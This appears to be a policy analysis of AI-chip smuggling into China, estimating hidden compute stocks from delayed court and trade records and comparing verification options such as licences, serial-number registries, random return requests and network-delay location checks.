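When Nvidia publishes its quarterly accounts, the oldest sales in them are about four months old. In the American criminal cases, the median time from the first alleged act to charges is 31 months.

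Epoch AI also reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate covers new chips rather than the whole stock, but the two grow at similar rates after several years of steady growth, because most of the stock is then recent. Growth has also slowed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gave an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A given delay matters less when growth is slower, but all these figures are for the whole world, and China's stock may be growing at a different pace.

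### Adding the chips nobody discovers

The formula so far assumes that every chip eventually comes to light. If only a share p ever does, the visible part of the stock is

p × 2^(−L/T).

With a 25 percent detection rate, a year's delay and a stock that doubles every year, the analyst sees 12.5 percent of the chips. Usually, though, the analyst knows the visible number and wants the total. Suppose the records show 50,000 H100e. The possible totals are

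50,000 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5) = 1,000,000 H100e

50,000 ÷ (0.25 × 0.5) = 400,000 H100e

50,000 ÷ (0.80 × 0.5) = 125,000 H100e.

The highest total is eight times the lowest, while the year's delay changes each total by a factor of two. Eight is three doublings, so not knowing whether p is 10 or 80 percent creates as much uncertainty as not knowing whether the information is current or three years old. If growth is 2.6-fold a year, the three years become about 26 months. Faster publication alone would therefore leave the larger uncertainty, the value of p, unresolved.

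A delay is also easier to correct for, because an analyst who knows how fast the stock grows can update an old figure. But the latest growth rate is also unknown. An analyst at the end of 2025 who had the right figure for the end of 2024 (159,000 H100e, on Epoch AI's medians) might have tripled it in line with the world's stock, to 477,000, which is 28 percent below Epoch AI's later median of 663,000. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in 2025 to changes in export controls that gave smugglers more reason to act, and an old trend could not have included those changes.

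The detection rate affects estimates of growth less than estimates of size. If investigators find 10 percent of the chips every year and the total they have found triples, the real stock has tripled too. They don't need to know the rate is 10 percent, only that it has stayed the same. If the rate doubles because a government hires more investigators, a real tripling looks like a sixfold increase.

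### When discovery comes gradually

Shipments do not all surface after the same delay. Some appear in a newspaper within three months and others in an indictment three years later. A more general formula lets the chance of discovery rise with a shipment's age:

observed(t) = ∫ s(u) F(t − u) du.

Here s(u) is the rate at which chips arrived at time u, and F(t − u) is the chance that someone discovers a shipment within a time t − u of its arrival. The integral adds up all arrivals up to time t, each multiplied by its chance of having been discovered. F starts near zero and levels off at p. The simpler formula is the case where F jumps from zero to p at age L.

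In an invented example, a shipment has a 5 percent chance of being detected in the year it arrives, 15 percent by the end of the next year and 25 percent by the end of the year after that.

| Chips arrived | Number | Chance of discovery so far | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| Last year | 200,000 | 15% | 30,000 |
| This year | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | | 75,000 |

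Investigators have found 75,000 chips, or 11 percent of the stock. An analyst who knew that a quarter of all smuggled chips are eventually discovered, and divided 75,000 by 25 percent, would get 300,000 chips, less than half the true number. The right divisor for a growing stock is the share discovered so far, which is lower than the share that will eventually be discovered.

The example also shows that such records are a poor way to detect a surge. If 800,000 chips had arrived this year instead of 400,000, the total would have been 57 percent higher, at 1.1 million. The number discovered would have been only 27 percent higher, at 95,000, and one large court case could produce the same increase.

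Varied delays do have one advantage for the observer. Suppose that every chip which will ever be discovered has the same chance of surfacing each month, with an average delay of τ months. For a steadily growing stock, the integral then gives a visible share of

p ÷ (1 + 0.693 × τ/T).

If the stock doubles every year and the delay averages one year, the detected share of the stock is 59 percent of p, compared with 50 percent if every chip takes exactly a year to detect. If the delay averages two years, the share is 42 percent of p, compared with 25 percent if every chip takes exactly two years. Putting an average delay into the simple formula exaggerates the loss because early discoveries make up for some of the very late ones.

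### China's stock at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's medians put the smuggled stock at 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 663,000 by the end of 2025. An observer exactly one year behind, who eventually learned of every chip, would have missed

1 − 159,000 ÷ 663,000 ≈ 76 percent.

(Both figures leave out chips smuggled before 2024, which were probably few enough to make little difference.)

The same observer would have missed only 64 percent of the physical chips, because Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 466,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. The missing share of computing power is larger because the 2025 chips, roughly half of them Blackwells, were faster. For an observer 18 months behind, that share rises to about 90 percent, though this figure is less certain because it relies on Epoch AI's rough division of 2024 into quarters.

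Real observers had less information than the one in this calculation. At the end of 2025, the most recent detailed public estimate was CNAS's figure of 103,000 H100e for 2024. That was 16 percent of Epoch AI's later total for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power, so an observer a year behind, who missed 76 percent of them, missed about 25 percent of the total. That 25 percent depends heavily on how much smuggling there was. Epoch AI says that the nearly 300,000 H100e in known allegations equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling, 290,000 H100e, smuggled chips would be 19 percent of the total, and the observer would miss about 15 percent of the total. At the high end, 1.6 million H100e, smuggled chips would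 be 57 percent of the total, and the observer would miss about 43 percent. Both calculations assume that the smuggled stock grew by the same proportion during 2025 as in the median estimates.

Legal imports show up much sooner than smuggled chips. Epoch AI's production data put Nvidia's 2024 H20 sales at about 963,000 chips, or 144,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled that year, but the H20 sales appeared in Nvidia's public accounts within about four months.

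Chips made in China are harder to count, and waiting does not necessarily help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has become China's largest supplier of AI computing power, ahead of Nvidia, if chips are counted at their rated speed. Yet the production data give the same figure for Huawei's Ascend 910B, 100,000 chips, in each of the first three quarters of 2024. A note warns readers not to take the ranges around these numbers "too literally", because they are not based on a revenue model. A 25 percent error in the 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources would be 300,000 H100e, well over half of what the year's delay hid. Even up-to-date smuggling data would therefore leave China's total uncertain.

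### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar problem and has set itself deadlines for detection. It has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The deadlines roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb.

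The equivalent for chips is the time from acquiring them to finishing a dangerous training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates this time for a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training.

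| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | 2 years |

That is a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train, which would take just under five days on 10,000 H100e. A run a hundred times the limit would take about 12 days on 100,000 H100e, or about four months on 10,000. These times assume that the chips are already installed and connected.

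The 400 diverted H100s in the Kuala Lumpur example could reach the limit in 29 days. A database listed their arrival in Malaysia after 60 days, and a researcher recognised the diversion after 270. By the IAEA's logic, the deadline for detecting a large cluster would be days or weeks, and even monthly trade statistics would often come too late.

The IAEA's other main tool, material accounting, works better for chips. An operator adds receipts to the opening stock, subtracts shipments and compares the result with a physical count. A data centre that starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors count 11,400, 100 are unaccounted for. Comparing Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs with the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued is an incomplete version of this calculation.

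Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas much of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid that operators can measure only approximately. In a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Chip production is also concentrated in very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

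The comparison with safeguards fails because outsiders lack the same access to AI chips. Under safeguards, a country declares what it holds, and inspectors may then enter its sites to check. China has not declared its AI chips to the United States or given it the right to enter sites and check them. Outsiders have to rely on traders' paperwork, some of which is written to deceive them.

There is also no fixed quantity of chips that matters. The 8-kilogram threshold comes from physics and barely changes, but better training methods keep lowering the number of chips needed for a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. A hidden cluster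 that is harmless when the count misses it may therefore become dangerous later, even if no chips are added.

However, missing chips become relatively less important over time, unlike missing plutonium. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips that go missing today will have about one-eighteenth of their present share of it in three years. Many will also have broken down or become too slow to be worth their electricity.

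### The dispute over what to count

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking the chips because a government could hide the buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Twenty such clusters could share one large training run as methods for training across distant sites improve. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using one site, a government set on breaking an agreement could afford it. Scher and Thiergart would also watch data-centre construction but expect this to be less reliable.

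If they are right, existing trade records are a weak substitute for tracking. At the prices used earlier, 5,000 GPUs would cost $150 million to $250 million, less than a tenth of the value of what Taiwan sent to Malaysia in April 2025. An analyst would not notice them in a monthly total and might wait years for a court case to reveal them.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the existing stock of chips the harder problem. They argue that once every new chip is tracked from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement begins, because no new ones can disappear afterwards. They estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for, assuming that most of the 4.5 million without a known owner could be traced with more effort. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e. In the test they cite, a computer program found every data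 centre above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Late records are still useful for such an inventory. A sales file from 2024 can help inspectors find a server in 2027 if the file exists and is accurate, so the detection rate matters far more than the delay. Finding small clusters would also be slow. Scher and colleagues would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day of their treaty, but expect to reach clusters of 100 H100e only around day 100 and clusters of 16 H100e in the second year.

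However, growth makes the old stock less important. If tracking of new chips were complete from the first day, the tracked share of the stock after L months would be 1 − 2^(−L/T), the same formula that gives a late observer's blind spot. At 2.6-fold annual growth, inspectors would have tracked 62 percent of all computing power after one year and 85 percent after two, even if they never found any old chips. That would be reassuring about the balance between countries, but much less so about an agreement that bans training above a fixed level of capability, because the million hidden chips could do more each year as methods improve.

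A third view is that smuggling is too small, or the chips too hard to use, to change the balance between the United States and China. This view includes the objections from Nvidia and ChinaTalk about servicing smuggled chips. Worldwide figures partly support it. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, so everything smuggled in two years would equal about a month of those shipments. Epoch AI also estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

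CNAS takes the opposite view and says smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the American controls. Three percent of the world's stock is also a third of China's, and Epoch AI compares it to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American AI company, at the time. The chips might change little if they are spread among hundreds of buyers, but a few companies that pooled them could train models that the controls were meant to prevent. The effect depends on who holds the chips, and the estimates cover only the total.

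Late information would matter less if chips were installed slowly. If chips take six months to go into service, an observer who learns of them after a year is only six months behind the working stock. The unseen share then falls from 50 to 29 percent for a stock that doubles every year, or from 62 to 38 percent for one that grows 2.6-fold. But there are no published figures on how long smuggled chips usually sit unused.

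### Which decisions can wait a year

Year-old data is usually recent enough for setting export policy. The main changes to the American chip rules since October 2022 took effect between nine and 17 months apart, so data that was a year old would usually still have been available for the next revision. Policy has also sometimes been delayed for reasons other than late data. The surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia was public on 12 May 2025, but a general licence requirement for Malaysia took effect 556 days later. The US government had written the AI Diffusion Rule before the surge and never enforced it.

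Policy also depends more on trends than on exact totals. An official deciding whether to require licences for Malaysia needs to know whether diversion through Southeast Asia is large and growing, and late records can establish that if the detection rate is steady. They are less useful for judging a rule soon after it starts. If a smuggling scheme began on 19 November 2026, the day the latest rule took effect, and took the median 31 months to produce charges, the public would learn of it in June 2029. A fall in new cases during 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence that the rule was working.

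Warning of a sudden build-up has to come sooner. Suppose a government secretly acquires 100,000 H100e within three months, at a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion. Trade statistics might show an unusual flow within weeks, as they did for Malaysia, but not who was buying or why. Identifying the companies could take two more months, and proving diversion could take a year or more. Once the chips were running, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues plan for similar speeds in their proposed treaty, which would give a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

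Watching for construction may make up for the delay in the records. A single site for 100,000 H100e needs about 100 megawatts, and satellites could spot it long before it opened. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips each in existing buildings would be much harder to find, so Scher and Thiergart's argument for tracking chips still applies.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival powers to deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. A government can sabotage a project only if it finds out about it in time, and the strategy relies on espionage for this. The paper compares the strategic importance of AI chips to that of uranium, and recommends that governments monitor shipments and keep inventories of chips mainly to stop terrorists and small hostile states from getting them. Year-old trade records could help identify a supplier of chips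 to such groups, but would be of little use against a project that takes weeks.

Estimates of China's total stock would be too uncertain to reveal a build-up even if they were up to date. An extra 100,000 H100e would be about 5 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's interval for smuggling alone is 1.3 million H100e wide. An analyst would have to spot the build-up in a particular order, shipment or building.

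## Records that would shorten the delay

Outside analysts have mostly had to infer diversion from documents that companies file for other reasons. Several newer rules and proposals would make sellers and data centres report where the chips go, or use software to check. Some of these records would exist before a chip left its seller, and others within days of installation. Most would go only to a government or to Nvidia, so they would help officials far more than outsiders.

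### Licences and monthly reports

The November 2026 rule has the clearest effect on publication lag. BIS now receives an application before the goods leave if a sale to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence. If the requirement had applied in April 2025, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to name the company before shipping. The public learned the scale of Megaspeed's imports from The New York Times, 139 to 211 days after the main purchases.

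However, an application helps only if officials doubt what the buyer tells them. The Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed when those purchases began. In the Super Micro case, an application would presumably have named a Southeast Asian company as the user, as the allegedly false paperwork did.

According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), sales to companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must report, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also puts the duty on the seller's side. If the exporter filed as soon as each month ended, the oldest sale in a report would be about 31 days old.

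Smugglers may well try to use this exemption. Hao Global was a dormant Texas company and Janford Realtor was a Florida company, so a similar front company might pass the headquarters test. BIS would then learn of the sale only after the chips had gone.

The rule's other main part concerns capacity rented to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. According to National Law Review, the bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, and they must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign to resolve before selling. Those records stay in the exporter's files until someone asks for them, so they could shorten an investigation but probably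 wouldn't prompt one.

Data centres that already rent large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But BIS maintains that exporting chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), although Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. An operator that applies may therefore give BIS evidence of what the agency considers a past violation, so some operators have a reason to stop the service quietly instead.

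### Malaysia's permits

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country would need a permit, and told companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. If a trader complies, Malaysian officials have a record of the shipment a month before it takes place.

A smuggler who declares servers as tea or electronic components does not apply for a permit. The permit requirement may help more with confirmation lag, because it gives Malaysia its own grounds to act without waiting for an American case.

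The permit does not cover chips that enter Malaysia and stay there. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This could supply the figure that trade statistics lack: how many imported chips are running. Suppose a data centre reports importing 10,000 GPUs and using 8 megawatts. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, that power would run

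8,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 4,000 GPUs

8,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 5,700 GPUs.

Between 4,300 and 6,000 GPUs would then be idle, in storage or elsewhere. An official could ask about them within weeks of receiving the report, whereas an outside researcher might need months to find the building. Outsiders could do the same calculation only if Malaysia published the figures by site.

### Ten methods compared

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of possible checks. It covers ten methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year, and rates each on how established it is, how hard it is to evade and how much access it needs.

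| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Requests to return randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks based on network delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Inspections through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
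| Stricter customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of those customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |

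The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results, and the "high" ones look generous. A high rating means that a method is difficult to evade even for a well-funded group linked to a state. Yet dummy servers allegedly defeated on-site inspection in the Super Micro case, and Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe several ways to fake the result of a location check.

They recommend combining the methods by running location checks continuously, following up missed or suspicious responses with a video inspection, and sending inspectors only to the riskiest sites. This order makes sense because location checks are cheap enough to cover every installed chip, while inspections cost more but give better evidence about a few.

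### Matching serial numbers

A seller knows the serial numbers of the machines it ships, and a data centre can list those it has installed. Comparing the lists shows which machines never arrived or have since left, and whether two sites claim the same one. The 50,000-GPU gap at Megaspeed came from comparing totals, so nobody outside could tell which machines were missing, but matching serial numbers would have identified them.

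A central registry of owners could also have saved time with the GB300 rack in Shanghai. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer, but an official could have looked up the serial number in the registry and found the last registered buyer the same day.

BIS does not yet have records of the chips currently on site. Licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres in BIS's "validated end user" programme had to keep such logs and report twice a year, but according to A&O Shearman, the November rule abolished that programme along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

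Recording serial numbers could easily start with the licensed H200 trade. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to review every shipment to China (Federal Register, 2026), and that laboratory could record the serial numbers while it has the goods. Resales in other countries would be harder to track because Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors and then many small resellers, and foreign companies may refuse to share their records.

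### Checking that the chips are still there

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. Suppose 37 percent of a company's chips are missing, as in the Megaspeed comparison. An inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips will come across at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.63^10 ≈ 99 percent.

If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 numbers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is missing. Sampling therefore works well for detecting large diversions, but less well when a company sells a few servers from a large data hall.

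Visits also have to be repeated, because a company can move its chips the day after one. If inspectors come every six months and the chips may leave on any day, the next visit comes three months later on average. Super Micro's own audit took place about three months after the busiest weeks of the alleged diversion, and by then the replicas were ready. Avellar and Grunewald say inspectors should test whether the equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the identity of the people they meet, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it.

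Random return requests would let officials check chips without travelling to them. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a specified chip to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office in the same country, where staff would examine it. A well-organised smuggler might get one chip back in time, since Guangzhou is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, but is unlikely to manage it for hundreds.

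The burden on honest owners seems small. A study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that operators replaced 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 136,000 GPUs would replace about 600 a year, so 300 return requests would increase removals by about half. But the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and there is no registry to draw the numbers from.

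All these checks start from a list of declared chips, so the list of sites to visit would leave out someone who bought chips through an unknown reseller. The IAEA's early safeguards also concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

Insiders may know about such deals from the first day. Anyone who helped stage the replicas in the Super Micro case, for example, could have told investigators. Rewarding insiders for tips would mainly shorten recognition lag. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips. But a front company in Malaysia with no assets may never pay its fine, and an employee in China would take a serious personal risk by reporting to Washington. There is no good estimate of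 how many months rewards would save.

### Locating a chip by network delay

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message. A server at a known address sends a random number over the internet, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no farther away than

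(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km.

Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. A faster reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in Hong Kong, unless someone has extracted its key or taken over the server. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away, the connection may take an indirect route, or the operator may have added delay on purpose. If the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of the physical limit, a fast private line can make a distant chip look close.

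Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s.

With weekly checks, a chip that left a data centre would miss a check within seven days. But the method does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, so a smuggler could say that the missing servers were waiting for a building. A deadline for the first check would limit that excuse. The replicas could not have responded to a check, because they did not work. If buyers had 90 days from delivery to connect their chips, the deadline for the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have passed by mid-August, seven months before the charges.

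Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a product of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool for Commerce Department audits and would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported, and 100,000 is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips of all makes that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

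### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China's access to chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

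Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include all three in the final bill. Congress had not yet voted at that point, but it has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

The draft allows site inspections, sworn company statements or location signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), so its effect on detection will depend on how the Commerce Department applies it. Location signals could reduce the recognition lag to days. A sworn statement might only add to the false documents smugglers already prepare.

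Opponents doubt that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also argued that tracking is unnecessary, and in October it described the diversion found so far as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about suspected tracking functions in the H20, the company warned that backdoors and remote kill switches would give hackers a way in.

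Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to claim that this is infeasible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate. The "drop in the ocean" argument is also weak if Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, since even the low end of its range puts smuggled chips at 19 percent of China's computing power.

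The security objection is stronger. The act would only provide for locating chips, not disabling them, but Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to fear that location checks will lead to remote control.

### BIS's budget and the number of chips

Reading these new records would take staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would leave the agency short of resources. The money has to cover export controls on every kind of civilian product with military uses, from machine tools to chemicals.

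No official count of AI-chip shipments is public, but Taiwan's trade figures give a rough idea of the workload for export-control officers. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in April 2025 were equal in value to 54,800 to 91,300 GPUs, or about 6,900 to 11,400 eight-GPU servers. CNAS counted six American export-control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia. Divided among them, one month of trade on this one route would come to between 1,100 and 1,900 servers each.

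Six officers who each visited one site a week could make about 300 visits a year, which would have to cover all controlled goods. That might be enough to sample the largest data centres, but not to follow up every missed location check or doubtful licence application. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want software to compare the documents and private auditors to do most of the inspections. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, and it would have to ensure that they were not lenient with the companies paying them. Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip makers to run the network for location checks, which would cost at most 2.8 percent of the requested budget.

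### Chips the new records would miss

None of these measures would do much to detect chips already in China. Nvidia could offer location software for older models, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it. The measures would therefore not provide a count to replace Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. Huawei's Chinese-made processors fall outside the American and Malaysian rules.

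Rented capacity is only partly covered. A data centre may still provide Chinese companies with the capacity of about 750 H100s without a licence. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for how much computing such a customer could do: peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips. With H100s at 2 × 10^15 operations a second, half of that speed in practice and 16 days (1.38 million seconds), the result is

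2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 1.38 × 10^6 × 750 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

One data centre below the threshold could therefore reach the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about two weeks. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, but a customer could rent from ten unconnected providers, and BIS would have to compare their customer records to notice this.

Another exception covers recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. To use it, suppliers have to give BIS certain information, and systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. An auditor could not tell these uses apart by checking the chips' location, which is the same either way, and would need the data centre's usage logs.

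Even good records may be available to only one government or company. BIS receives the American licence applications, Malaysia receives its own permits and Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, so noticing a server that passes through several countries may require all three to share data. An outside analyst would see none of this data unless someone published it. When Congress last released licence files, the approvals were six to twelve months old.
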